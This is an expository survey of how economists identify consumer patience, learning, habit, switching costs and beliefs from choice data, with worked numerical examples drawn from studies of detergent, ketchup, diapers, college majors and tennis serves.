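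### Estimating patience

The detergent study did not yield a precise estimate of patience. According to Ching and colleagues, raising the weekly discount factor from 0 to 0.995 improved the log-likelihood by only about 6 points, though this was enough to reject myopia statistically.

Ching and colleagues suggest that detergent buyers had little to gain from trying brands because they were already fairly sure about them. When consumers know every brand fully, patient and impatient ones make the same choices, so no amount of data can identify the discount factor. The flat likelihood in the detergent study is therefore weak evidence about whether shoppers look ahead in other markets.

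To estimate patience, researchers look for something that changes a person's future without changing her present utility. In one American drug insurance scheme, for example, patients paid 25% of the cost of their medicines while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there to $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same today whether she has spent $1,000 or $2,400. If she cuts back as she approaches $2,510 late in the year, she is presumably thinking of the bills to come, since a myopic patient would not cut back until the price went up.

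In the detergent model, how much a brand's price varies and how often it advertises play this role. A myopic shopper cares only about today's price and what she already knows, whereas a forward-looking one also considers future deals and information. But such variables can mislead, as in the case of doctors whom sales representatives have not yet visited about a new drug. In 2012, Chintagunta, Goettler and Kim proposed that if the doctors who will later receive more visits prescribe the drug less now, they may be waiting to learn about it without risk. Ching and colleagues object that representatives may spend more time on sceptical doctors, who would prescribe less even if they never thought ahead.

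Even a valid variable of this kind may not determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that it yields an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor, but which can have more than one solution. In the keyboard example, suppose the new layout is equally awkward on either day for someone who has never used it. Its first-day utility is then −0.5, and the discount factor must be 0.6. This solution is unique because only one later day matters. With a longer future, the value of tomorrow itself depends on the discount factor, so the equation is no longer linear and may have several solutions.

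Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two options. People choose one option 50% of the time in one state and 49% of the time in another, although it provides the same immediate utility in both. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the difference equally well, because people could care little about the future while the two states lead to futures of very different value, or care a great deal while the difference in value is small. Only a finite number of solutions lie below any chosen limit short of 1, so an analyst could search for them all, and might rule some out as implausible or use a second variable to choose between them. If no discount factor fits the choices, the assumption that immediate utility is the same in both states was wrong.

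The solution is unique in problems where a later action wipes out the effect of today's choice, as replacing a bus engine does. Learning usually has no such reset. Unless she forgets, a consumer who tries the new brand and then goes back to the familiar one still knows what she found out, so the result doesn't cover her. The equation also requires the analyst to observe the state, which here includes the quality the consumer perceives, and nobody records that.

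Hao and colleagues use weaker restrictions that economic theory often implies, such as that a payoff rises with profitability. They applied this restriction to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. For fields where corn followed corn about 40% of the time, it implied a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, but Hao and colleagues point out that studies that estimate it often find lower values. If consumers are similarly impatient, the conventional values overstate how much they gain from trying a product.

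People may also be present-biased, which means they give everything after today an extra penalty on top of the ordinary discount for each further period. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov show that, in theory, choices usually identify both discount factors if the analyst has at least two suitable restrictions on present utility. In practice, only the product of the two factors is easy to estimate, because they enter the equations in nearly the same way. In simulations of a three-period model, the individual estimates were imprecise even though both factors were provably identified.

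The same confusion can arise over a trial purchase. Suppose Paula multiplies all later utility by 0.7 but doesn't discount it further. She needs eight later purchases to justify trying the new brand, the same number she would need with no present bias and an ordinary discount factor of 0.9. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for behaviour that only present bias explains, such as paying to restrict one's own future choices.

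### When the analyst can see the outcomes

Most of these difficulties are worse because nobody records how good each use of a product was. Researchers who study workers have better data, since they can often see wages as well as jobs. *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning* (Bunting, Diegert and Maurel, 2024) proves what an analyst can recover from such data. In its model, a worker's wage depends on observed characteristics, abilities she already knows about, abilities she discovers on the job, and luck. The analyst sees only her choices, her characteristics and the wages she actually earned.

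If workers start with no private knowledge of their abilities, the analyst can recover the wage equation and the distributions of ability and luck without assuming that either distribution is normal. A worker's undiscovered ability can affect her choices only through the wages she has already received, which the analyst also sees, so the analyst can correct for who stays in a job. Suppose half of new workers earn a high wage in their first year and half earn a low one, and 80% of the high earners stay but only 40% of the low earners do. Among those who stay, high earners outnumber low earners by two to one. Weighting each remaining high earner by 1/0.8 and each remaining low earner by 1/0.4 restores the original even split.

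The correction fails if everyone leaves after a bad enough start, because nobody with that history remains to be weighted. Bunting and colleagues therefore assume that after every possible history some people still choose each option. Dora and Eve, who both gave up for good after the same bad experience, violate this assumption.

When workers also know something about their own abilities that the analyst doesn't, past wages no longer account for all their choices. Bunting and colleagues show that the analyst can still recover the model by assuming that luck and undiscovered abilities are normally distributed. The distribution of what workers already know can take almost any shape within a bounded range. With or without this private knowledge, the proof requires three periods of data if workers are discovering one ability, and two more periods for each additional ability.

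These results don't require workers to be Bayesian or to have correct expectations. Some workers could be overoptimistic, and others could consider only last year's wage. But the results cover only wages, abilities and how often people with a given history choose each job. To infer what workers want, the analyst still needs the usual assumptions about utility and beliefs.

In the brand example, a researcher with a record of every experience could see that the new brand's true quality is 1.5 without inferring it from purchases. The researcher still could not tell whether a buyer was more like Paula or Cora, because the two women make the same choices after the same experiences.

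### Assuming that expectations are correct

Economists usually fill the remaining gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. In bus maintenance, for example, the analyst can use the records to estimate how mileage changes, then treat that estimate as the manager's belief. The assumption is fairly believable for a manager who has watched the same buses for years.

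The assumption's meaning is less clear for someone trying a product for the first time. She cannot know the brand's true quality, or she would have nothing to learn. The assumption is usually interpreted to mean that she knows how quality varies across brands of its kind, so her prior mean equals the average quality of those brands. A prior mean of 0.5 for a brand with a true quality of 1.5 could then be rational, if new brands have an average quality of 0.5 and this one is unusually good.

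The analyst therefore has to decide which brands count as the same kind, and can't do so from the purchases alone. In the running example, every combination with m₀ − r = 0.5 fits the purchases equally well. Averaging the familiar brand and the new one gives a prior mean of 1.25 and a risk coefficient of 0.75. Using the new brand alone gives 1.5 and 1. Using a long list of earlier launches, many of them failures, might give 0.5 and 0. Brands that failed quickly are probably missing from the analyst's records but not from shoppers' memories. If so, averaging only the surviving brands would overstate what shoppers expected and make them seem more cautious than they are.

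A mistaken assumption about beliefs can also distort estimates of other parameters. Goettler and Clay studied customers who never switched tariff plans, although some would have been better off on another. According to Ching and colleagues, the researchers inferred the cost of switching by assuming that customers looked ahead, had rational expectations about how well each plan suited them, and reconsidered their plan every period. Under those assumptions, it took a switching cost of $208 a month to explain why nobody switched. Grubb and Osborne suggested in 2012 that customers may not think about their plan every month, in which case they could stay on a bad one even if switching cost very little.

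## Telling learning apart from habit, stockpiling and fixed tastes

Loyalty to a grocery brand, like loyalty to a tariff, can be hard to interpret. A shopper who buys the same ketchup every month may like it best, may buy it out of habit, or may know too little about other brands to risk switching. Learning models tend to attribute her loyalty to her beliefs, partly because most of them leave out the other explanations.

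### Why people buy the same brand again

Economists use the term "state dependence" for a causal effect of past choices on present ones. Learning is one source. Another is habit, where using a brand makes a person enjoy it more next time. If a shopper buys something on every trip, a switching cost, meaning the effort or discomfort of changing brands, leads to the same purchases as a habit, because a bonus for staying has the same effect on her choice as an equal penalty for leaving. Stockpiling also makes past purchases matter, since a shopper with a full cupboard can wait for a discount. Fixed tastes produce repeat buying without state dependence.

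*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) traces the problem to work on accidents in the 1940s and early 1950s. Some people have more accidents than others, either because they were always accident-prone or because one accident makes another more likely. Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that researchers need each person's history to tell these explanations apart.

Short purchase histories aren't enough to tell habit from fixed tastes. Suppose that in one town half the shoppers prefer brand A and half prefer brand B, and everyone buys their favourite 82% of the time. In another town everyone likes the two brands equally, but habit leads them to repeat their last purchase 70% of the time. In both towns, each brand has half the market and about 70% of purchases repeat the one before.

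The causes make different predictions when something changes:

| Cause of repeat buying | One-week price cut | Free sample | Entry of a new brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes, known to the shopper | Sales rise, then return to normal | No change | People who like it buy it from the start |
| Habit | Some extra buyers return, but the effect fades as they switch away | Purchases rise for a while, if use alone forms the habit | Sales start slowly because everyone is used to another brand |
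| Learning | Some first-time buyers stay and others don't come back | Purchases by people new to the brand rise or fall, depending on how good the sample was | People try it, then sort themselves into those who like it and those who don't |
| Stockpiling | Sales rise, then fall below normal while people use up their stock | People put off their next purchase | People buy it once their old stock runs out |

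A free sample separates the causes best, because only learning makes its effect on later purchases depend on how the sample compared with expectations. But analysts mostly have to use price cuts, where the predictions overlap. For example, if most first-time buyers are pleased with the brand, habit and learning both imply that some will buy it again.

### Tastes flexible enough to explain everything

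Longer purchase histories can distinguish the two towns. A shopper who bought A and then B has a 50% chance of buying B next in the first town, and a 70% chance in the second. In the first town, where tastes are fixed, the order of purchases doesn't affect their probability, so AAB and ABA should be equally common. In the town with the habit, 10.5% of shoppers buy AAB and only 4.5% buy ABA.

This reasoning assumes that each person's tastes stay the same from trip to trip. In 1984 the econometrician Gary Chamberlain showed that, without such restrictions, permanent differences between shoppers can explain any pattern of purchases. An analyst could claim that 10.5% of shoppers were always going to buy A, A and then B, that 4.5% were always going to buy A, B and then A, and so on for all eight possible histories. This account fits the data perfectly, even though each shopper's type is permanent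 and no purchase affects any other. Chamberlain's proof also covers the influence of prices, and it holds even if nobody's choices are completely predetermined. The conclusion is that "a truly nonparametric test cannot exist".

The result means that analysts cannot prove state dependence from purchase records without making assumptions about how tastes vary. Habits and learning may still matter, and analysts can still test for state dependence by restricting how tastes vary. For example, the probit model assumes that the random parts of utility are normally distributed. No pattern of correlation over time between these random parts can produce purchases in which only the last choice helps to predict the next, so an analyst who accepts the model can estimate a separate effect of the last purchase. Chamberlain distrusted this test because it relies heavily on the normal distribution.

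Keane (2013), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, is less troubled by this, since any conclusion from data needs some assumptions. Keane also doubts that a model with such unrestricted types could forecast anything. If every past sequence of prices has its own type of shopper, the model cannot predict purchases under a new sequence. This seems right for ordinary groceries, because few people can have been certain to buy A, A and B regardless of what happened in between. A firm could also post free samples to randomly chosen households. Their types would then match everyone else's on average, so a difference in later purchases would have to come from the sample.

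Without an experiment, an analyst might look for something that affects today's choice only through earlier choices, as Chamberlain suggested. One candidate is last month's price, which nobody pays today, but Keane points out that it could matter even to people who bought nothing last month. Shoppers may compare today's price with past ones, use past prices to predict the next discount, or take a low price as a sign of low quality. A test based on past prices can also miss learning. Well-known brands may charge more because people trust them, which could hide the benefit of having attracted customers with low prices.

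Under more ordinary restrictions on tastes, some state dependence remains, but much less than a simple model suggests. Keane describes a 1997 study of ketchup purchases by 1,150 consumers. In a model without lasting differences in taste, buying a brand last time had the same effect as a 27-cent price cut on a product that cost about $1.20. The effect fell to 9 cents when the model allowed people to differ in how much they liked each brand, and to 5 cents when it allowed for seven kinds of difference, including tastes that drift over time.

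Keane concludes from this and later work that differences in taste explain more repeat buying than state dependence does. But an apparent taste in such a model may be a belief that the shopper formed before the records began, perhaps after buying one watery bottle.

### Does the last purchase matter less with experience?

If people repeat purchases because they learn from them, the last purchase should matter less to someone who already knows the brand well. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested this on margarine and frozen orange juice. They found that past purchases still mattered after they allowed flexibly for differences in taste and for temporary tastes that last more than one trip.

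In outline, their test adds three terms to the value of a brand:

a × L + b × N + c × (L × N).

L is 1 if the consumer bought the brand last time and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of times she has used it. If she is learning, c should be negative. The estimate of c was close to zero. Dubé and colleagues concluded that learning did not fit their data and that past purchases change people's preferences directly, creating a form of loyalty.

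Ching and colleagues make two objections. One is that the effect of learning falls steeply at first and then levels off, while the test's formula requires it to change by the same amount with every use. In the running example, an average experience raises perceived quality by 0.5 on the first use, 0.17 on the second, 0.05 on the fourth and less than 0.01 on the tenth. In a sample of mostly experienced buyers, c could be close to zero because nearly all the learning had happened earlier.

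The other objection is that a first use can raise or lower someone's opinion of a brand. In the running example, 16% of first-time users think less of the brand afterwards. If the brand had been exactly as good as people expected, half would. For risk-neutral consumers, the average effect on perceived quality would then be zero for both the first use and the fiftieth, even though everyone was learning.

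These objections explain why c might be zero, but not why the last purchase still matters to experienced buyers. If simple Bayesian learning were the only cause, a should also be close to zero for people who have used a brand dozens of times. Ching and colleagues accept that an effect among fully informed consumers may be a sign of something besides learning. They add that people who forget, or who give recent experiences extra weight, could keep responding to their last purchase.

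The test is therefore good evidence that the basic learning model does not fully explain how experienced shoppers buy margarine and orange juice. It is weak evidence about people who are new to a product, because presumably few shoppers are new to either.

### Learning and stockpiling

Stockpiling can be hard to distinguish from learning. Erdem, Keane and Sun fitted a learning model to essentially the same ketchup data that Erdem, Imai and Keane had used for a stockpiling model in 2003, and the two models fitted about equally well. Stockpiling ought to be easier to distinguish, since it gives people no reason to prefer one brand, so a stockpiling model has to assume differences in taste to explain loyalty.

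The two models also made similar predictions. Keane reports that in both studies, 20 to 30% of the extra sales during a temporary price cut were purchases people would otherwise have made later. Most of the rest came from people who would not otherwise have bought ketchup, and only about a fifth of the total came from rival brands. Both models also predict that frequent discounts make shoppers less willing to pay full price. In the learning model, this happens because discounts lower perceived quality, and in the stockpiling model, because shoppers start waiting for the next discount. A manager could use either model to decide how often to cut prices and reach much the same answer, but only the learning model implies that the discounts have damaged the brand's reputation.

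The obvious solution is to put both causes in one model, but Ching and colleagues explain that this was not feasible in 2013. The analyst would have had to track perceived quality, uncertainty, stocks at home, and present and past prices for every brand.

Erdem, Katz and Sun tried a simpler test in 2010. If shoppers use past prices to judge quality, past prices should matter less to those who know the brand well. If they use past prices to time their purchases, experience with the brand should make little difference. The study found evidence of both behaviours for ketchup and diapers.

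Diapers are especially useful because a first birth brings parents into the market for reasons unrelated to any brand. Ching, Erdem and Keane studied diaper purchases with a method that approximates future value instead of solving the planning problem. A parent's present utility from buying a brand depends on how uncertain she is about it now. Buying the brand changes her uncertainty, and the new level affects only the future value of the purchase. The method uses this difference to detect purchases that parents make partly to learn. The study found that learning and deliberate trial were quite important for diapers, and that stockpiling was much less important.

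Che, Erdem and Öncü found in 2011 that parents try other brands more often around the time their baby moves up a size. This is consistent with learning, because experience with one size is only a partial guide to the next. Habit alone would give parents no particular reason to experiment then, although a change of size might also interrupt a habit.

### Learning and switching costs in detergent

*Consumer learning, switching costs, and heterogeneity* (Osborne, 2010) includes both learning and switching costs in one model. Like Erdem and Keane's detergent study, it used purchases from Sioux Falls, and its data covered the arrival of three new liquid brands. To separate the two causes, it compared the effect of ever having tried a new brand with the effect of having used it last time. If two people have each used a new detergent once, one on her last purchase and the other five purchases ago,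 both have had the same chance to learn about it, but only the first would face a cost of switching away from it now.

Osborne also had to allow for differences in how much people care about price. New brands often start with a discount, so bargain hunters buy them early and stop when the price goes up. They look like people who tried the product and disliked it, so a model that left them out could overestimate learning.

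The estimates supported both causes. Changing brands cost the average consumer the equivalent of $1.35, about 30% of the price of an average-sized package, and people were quite unsure how much they would like the new brands. In an earlier version from 2007, Osborne found that consumers started with very similar expectations of the new products but differed greatly in how much they liked each one after using it. Removing the uncertainty would have raised the new products' market shares by 24 to 58%.

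Without learning, the model underestimated the effect of introductory discounts by as much as two to three times, and long-run cross-price elasticities by up to 45%. These elasticities measure how much one brand's sales change when another brand's price changes by 1%. Competition authorities use them to predict the effects of mergers, so an authority that ignored learning could underestimate how much a merger would raise prices.

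Keane warns that models with no dynamics err in the opposite direction, overestimating cross-price elasticities because they attribute too many of the extra sales during a discount to customers switching from rivals. The direction of the error therefore depends on which causes the analyst leaves out.

Ching and colleagues question whether Osborne measured switching costs. Osborne's model adds to a learning model an effect of the last purchase on the next choice, but this effect could also come from habit, stockpiling or the extra weight people give to recent experiences. It is safer to conclude that the basic learning model missed something than that changing detergent costs people $1.35.

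Another way to separate the causes is to ask shoppers what they prefer. Ching and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Shin, Misra and Horsky that combined stated preferences with purchase records to distinguish learning from differences in taste. If a shopper says she prefers a brand before her recorded purchases begin, the analyst doesn't have to attribute her loyalty to what she learned afterwards, though her answer could still reflect earlier learning.

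### Methods that cancel out tastes

Some newer methods avoid assumptions about how tastes are distributed across people. Aguirregabiria (2022), in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, does this by comparing purchase histories in which the effect of tastes cancels out. The method needs at least four purchases per household.

An analyst can tell the two towns apart by comparing how many shoppers buy AABB with how many buy ABAB. Both histories start with A, end with B and contain two purchases of each. If tastes are fixed and nothing else matters, the two histories are equally common, however tastes vary across the town. In the town where people repeat their last purchase 70% of the time, AABB is 5.4 times as common, because it contains one switch instead of three. In a logit model with stable prices, a habit of that strength would produce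 the same ratio even if people also had different tastes. Aguirregabiria extends this approach to consumers who look ahead. The value of the future cancels out of the comparison just as tastes do, so the analyst doesn't have to solve the consumer's planning problem.

This does not contradict Chamberlain, because the method still assumes that tastes are constant and that the random part of utility follows the logit form. The method should be more reliable than those that also assume a particular distribution of tastes. Aguirregabiria cites simulations by Simonov, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi in which common methods of this second kind produced errors of more than twice the true effect, even with over three years of purchases, because they got households' starting points wrong. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, propose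 a remedy that assumes prices and choices had already settled into a stable pattern. They consider this assumption plausible for mature products, but it would not suit a newly launched brand.

Aguirregabiria's method can separate the effect of the last brand bought from the effect of the time since the last purchase. This helps distinguish stockpiling from habit, but not habit from learning. In the running example, if A is the familiar brand and B is the new one, learning alone makes AABB about 1.3 times as common as ABAB. An analyst who assumed habit was the only cause would wrongly infer a weak habit.

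Estimates become less precise when researchers make fewer assumptions. Aguirregabiria describes work by Kong, Dubé and Daljord that allows people to differ in almost any way, including in their switching costs. Under such weak assumptions, purchase data without a randomised experiment give only a range for the effect of past choices.

### What loyalty reveals about preferences

Suppose a shopper buys the familiar brand 62% of the time when both brands cost the same. She acts as if it were worth 0.5 more to her than the new one. Whether she would be better off changing to the new brand permanently depends on why she does this:

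| Cause of her loyalty | What the 0.5 represents | Effect of changing permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste | She enjoys the familiar brand more | She loses 0.5 on every purchase |
| Habit | She enjoys whichever brand she used last more | She loses 0.5 once, then enjoys the new brand just as much |
| Switching cost | She likes the brands equally, but changing is a nuisance | She loses 0.5 once |
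| Belief | She expects the new brand to be worse | She gains 0.5 on every purchase, if its true quality is 1.5 |

Habit and switching costs lead to the same purchases and the same loss from changing, but they call for different responses. Making it easier to switch would help a shopper who finds switching a nuisance, while taking away another shopper's habit would remove something she enjoys. Stockpiling also matters when inferring values, because a shopper who ignores her usual brand this week may simply have plenty of it at home.

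The causes can also reinforce one another. Osborne describes a consumer who buys a new product because she expects to like it, is disappointed, but keeps buying it because she has developed a switching cost. She may like another product better, so an observer who concluded from her repeat purchases that she thinks this one is especially good, or likes it best, would be wrong about what she wants.

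## Measuring beliefs or recovering them from choices

A shopper who never buys the new brand may dislike it, or may only expect to dislike it. The most direct way to find out is to ask her what she expects. Economists long avoided this because they trusted what people do more than what they say. Charles Manski objected in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that a researcher who refuses to ask about beliefs has to assume them, because the same choices can fit many combinations of tastes and beliefs. He recommended asking for probabilities, which models of choice use. Verbal answers are harder to compare, since one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "almost certain".

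### Turning answers into beliefs

Quality has no natural unit, so researchers can't just ask a shopper in a survey what quality she expects. They can ask her how the new brand is likely to compare with brands she knows. In the running example, the shopper's prior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, so she should say there is a 31% chance that the new brand is better than the familiar one. Pessimistic Paula and cautious Cora buy the same things, but Paula would also say 31%, while Cora would say 69%.

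Her answer depends on both what she expects and how sure she is, so the analyst needs a second question. Suppose she also knows a premium brand of quality 2, and thinks there is a 6.7% chance that the new brand is better than that. If her beliefs follow a normal curve, the familiar brand is 0.5 standard deviations above her prior mean and the premium brand is 1.5 above it. The two brands are 1 unit apart in quality, so her standard deviation is 1 and her mean is 0.5.

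Real answers are rarely this exact, because people tend to round. If she said 30% and 5%, the same calculation would give a mean of 0.53 and a variance of 0.80, which is close. If she rounded to the nearest ten and said 30% and 10%, the mean would be 0.31 and the variance 1.74. An analyst can allow for rounding by treating "10%" as anything from 5% to 15%. Small probabilities still need particular care, because a difference of a few percentage points there implies a large difference in uncertainty.

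Ratings also contain other errors. Suppose everyone has used the new brand once, so that their perceived qualities have a variance of 0.25, and their ratings add error with the same variance. Half of the variation in the ratings is then noise. An analyst who treated the ratings as exact would conclude that people respond to expected quality only about half as strongly as they really do.

The better method is to treat the rating as one more result of the hidden belief. The likelihood of a consumer's history already averages over the experiences x that nobody recorded. The analyst adds a factor for her rating, y:

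L = ∫ P₁(x) × … × P_T(x) × g(y − m(x)) × f(x) dx,

where m(x) is the perceived quality those experiences would have produced and g is the density of the rating error. Experiences that fit the rating badly now count for less. If a consumer who has used the brand once rates it at 0.5, the analyst's estimate of her perceived quality, before considering her later purchases, moves from 1.0 to 0.75. If ratings often change when people have learned nothing in between, the estimated error will be large and the ratings will have little influence.

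### What belief data have changed

*Learning About Computers* (Erdem, Keane and colleagues, 2005) included ratings in the likelihood in this way. The study followed people shopping for a personal computer and recorded which information sources they used in each period, how long they searched, what prices they expected and how they rated the brands.

Ching and colleagues explain that the ratings helped because people whose ratings move a lot after they consult a source must consider it accurate. Purchases alone would provide little evidence of this, since most people buy one computer and then stop looking.

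The data on expected prices showed that people expected price changes to reverse, so a price cut looked like a brief chance to buy. As a result, the estimated response to price was roughly 50% larger than in estimates that ignored expectations. Simulations of the model also implied that people put off buying partly to wait for lower prices, but more to learn about the computers.

Adeline Delavande's 2008 study of contraceptive choice asked women for probabilities instead of ratings. They stated how likely they thought various outcomes were with each method, including pregnancy and sexually transmitted infections. In the model, a method's value is the sum of each outcome's stated probability multiplied by how much women care about that outcome, so the analyst uses their choices to infer only how much they care. Without the stated probabilities, the analyst couldn't tell whether a woman who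 doesn't use condoms is unconcerned about infections or thinks she is unlikely to catch one. Delavande found that effectiveness, protection against infections and a partner's disapproval mattered most.

In a 2015 study, Ben Handel and Jonathan Kolstad asked employees of a large firm what they knew about their health plans, then linked the answers to their plan choices and medical claims. Many employees who would have saved money on a plan with a high deductible chose a more generous one. In a model without the survey answers, this looks like strong aversion to financial risk. Adding the answers lowered the estimated risk aversion, because some employees had not understood the cheaper plan. Confusing pessimism with caution therefore also affects estimates of how much insurance people want.

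Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar went further in 2015 by changing people's beliefs. They asked undergraduates at New York University what they expected to earn with different majors and how likely they were to choose each one. They then told the students what graduates actually earned and asked again.

A hypothetical example shows why the second round of answers is useful. A student gives herself an 80% chance of choosing economics over history, and expects economics to pay $30,000 a year more. After seeing the figures, she expects a difference of $20,000 and lowers the chance to 78%. Her log-odds of choosing economics fall from 1.39 to 1.27, a drop of 0.12 for a $10,000 change in expected earnings. At that rate, the original $30,000 gap accounts for only about 0.36 of the 1.39, and the rest is taste. An analyst who had only her first answers and attributed her whole preference to money would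 overstate the effect of earnings almost fourfold.

Wiswall and Zafar found a similar pattern among the actual students. Expected earnings and ability affected the choice of major, but tastes mattered most. Students who liked a subject also tended to expect higher earnings from it, so ignoring this link exaggerated the role of money. The study's weakness is that students reported intentions, which they may have adjusted because a researcher had just shown them a salary table.

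### Can people report what they believe?

Sceptics object that a shopper may have no opinion about a brand until someone asks, and will then invent one. Invented answers should be easy to detect because they won't help predict what she buys. The problem is harder if the question creates a lasting belief, so that she now notices the brand on the shelf. Researchers can check for this by surveying a random half of a panel and comparing the two halves' later purchases.

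Errors in people's answers would be more damaging if they were correlated with their tastes. Someone who is fond of her usual ketchup may understate the quality of other brands, and the analyst would mistake her fondness for a low opinion of their quality. Surveying more people like her would not remove this bias. If she exaggerates by the same amount each time, the analyst can remove it by surveying her before and after giving her new information and using the change in her answers.

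Researchers who don't ask people about their beliefs mostly assume rational expectations, which can also be wrong. A noisy answer is usually better than that assumption when people have had reason to think about the question, as computer buyers have, but it may not be better for a brand of detergent that nobody has considered.

### Measuring signals and attention

Researchers can also record people's experiences with a product. If the analyst knows how good a consumer's experience was, the model doesn't have to average over all the experiences she might have had. Ching and colleagues describe a 2009 study of doctors prescribing a new class of painkillers, in which Chintagunta, Jing and Jin used patients' diaries of how the drugs worked for them. They found that doctors learned both from the patient they were treating and from their other patients. One limitation is that the diary entries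 fell into a few categories, while the model treated them as points on a continuous scale.

Clinical trial results are another measurable signal. Sales visits to doctors become more effective after a favourable trial, which the standard learning model cannot explain, because in that model each additional signal matters less than the last. Ching and Ishihara proposed that sales visits mainly tell doctors about the latest evidence, so a visit is more effective when that evidence is favourable. They used trial results to measure what doctors could have known at each date, so they did not have to infer from prescriptions when the news arrived.

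Sometimes researchers know when a consumer received a signal but not what it was. In Mark Israel's study of car insurance, customers presumably learned about their insurer's service when they had an accident and made a claim. If a customer left soon afterwards, she had probably been disappointed.

But knowing what signal a person received is not enough to know how they interpreted it. Two doctors can read the same trial report and come away with different opinions because their opinions differed beforehand.

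Yingyao Hu, Yutaka Kayaba and Matthew Shum used eye movements to measure people's beliefs more directly. In their 2013 experiment, people chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards while a camera tracked where they looked. They treated looking longer at one option as a noisy sign that the person thought it was better. This let them estimate how beliefs changed without assuming that people followed Bayes' rule.

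Participants raised their opinion of an option after a success more readily than they lowered it after a failure. Someone following the estimated rule would earn less than an ideal Bayesian learner, by about a quarter of the participants' average earnings. Nobody asked the participants any questions, so questioning could not have given them beliefs they didn't already have. But people may also look at an option because they have already decided to pick it, in which case their eye movements would reflect choice as much as belief.

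### When the observer knows what people want

Choices reveal beliefs if the observer already knows the payoffs. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if a coin lands heads must think rain is more likely than not. Shoppers' payoffs are seldom this clear. Rawat and Rust suggest professional tennis as a better case, because it is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game.

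Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether leading players aimed their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. A server's beliefs are the chances he assigns to each kind of serve landing in and to then winning the rally. These may depend on the score and on where he aimed his last two first serves. Even with known payoffs, choices can't determine a separate belief for every situation, so the researchers described the beliefs with a 32-parameter formula.

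They estimated these chances once from the outcomes of the serves, and once by looking for the beliefs that best fit those outcomes while still making the server's choices of direction sensible. A gap between the two sets of estimates suggests that the server misjudges his own serves.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that servers could have done better, and that mistaken beliefs held them back more than poor planning did. By their estimates, Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic and could have won 91.5% by always serving in the best direction. Small improvements on each point add up: a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games instead of half. But the 91.5% estimate holds only if Djokovic doesn't notice the new pattern, and Anderson and colleagues don't recommend that players adopt it.

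The recovered beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server plans. The table compares how often servers actually won their service games with how often they would expect to win, according to the beliefs recovered under two assumptions:

| Server and receiver | Games won | Expected, if he plans for the current point | Expected, if he plans for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
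| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4% | 85.3% | 71.5% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

Andy Murray seems severely pessimistic if we assume he plans for the whole game, but his overall expectations are about right if he thinks only about the current point. This is because the estimates left very little room for random choice, especially in the model with the most foresight. A server who varies his serves must then believe that every direction gives him nearly the same chance of winning. To fit this, the estimated beliefs overstated how often he would fault and understated how often he would win a rally.

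The model with full foresight fitted best for only one of the ten pairings the researchers examined most closely (Djokovic serving to Nadal), which makes the extreme pessimism hard to believe. Researchers also disagree about whether top players misjudge their serves at all. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gauriot, Page and Wooders of nearly 500,000 serves, which found that players won about equally often in each direction, as we would expect if they were well informed. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to including serves at the body, collecting more serves for each pair of players, and allowing one serve to affect the next. The payoff is also slightly uncertain, because a player might save his best serve for a later game and so look mistaken in this one.

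### Watching outcomes as well as choices

Payoffs don't have to be known in advance if the analyst can vary the options and see what happens afterwards. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) gives conditions under which such data reveal both tastes and beliefs, including wrong beliefs. One of the paper's examples is an employer who hires more people from one group than another, although both groups do the job equally well. The employer may underestimate the second group or prefer the first.

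Suppose that a good hire is worth 1 to an employer and a bad one is worth −1, and that half of the candidates in each group would do well. Xavier thinks the chance that a candidate would do well is 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. Yvonne knows that it is 50% for both, but values anyone from the first group 0.2 more and anyone from the second 0.2 less. Both employers value a candidate from the first group at 0.2 and one from the second at −0.2, so they hire the same people.

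Now suppose an insurer promises to make up the difference whenever a hire turns out badly, so beliefs about performance no longer matter. Xavier values every candidate at 1, while Yvonne values candidates from the first group at 1.2 and those from the second at 0.8. If each could hire a temporary worker worth 0.9 instead, Xavier would hire from both groups and Yvonne only from the first. Performance records then show that Xavier's beliefs were wrong.

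Duraj's results cover far more general cases, but they hold only if the options vary a great deal and the person's private information doesn't depend on which options are offered. The analyst must also see the outcome whatever the person chose, but employers, for example, rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

### When people choose how much to find out

So far, the person's information has been given. Theories of rational inattention assume that people decide how much to learn before choosing, and that learning costs effort. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, examine what an analyst can recover from such choices when beliefs may be wrong. In their model, the cost of learning is proportional to how much it reduces a person's uncertainty. If she learns the best amount, she chooses option j with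 probability

P_j = w_j e^(v_j/λ) / (w_1 e^(v_1/λ) + … + w_J e^(v_J/λ)).

Here v_j is the option's actual value, λ is the cost of information, and w_j is how often she expects to choose the option, given her prior. The formula is a logit with an extra weight for her prior beliefs, and the randomness comes from her imperfect attention rather than passing moods.

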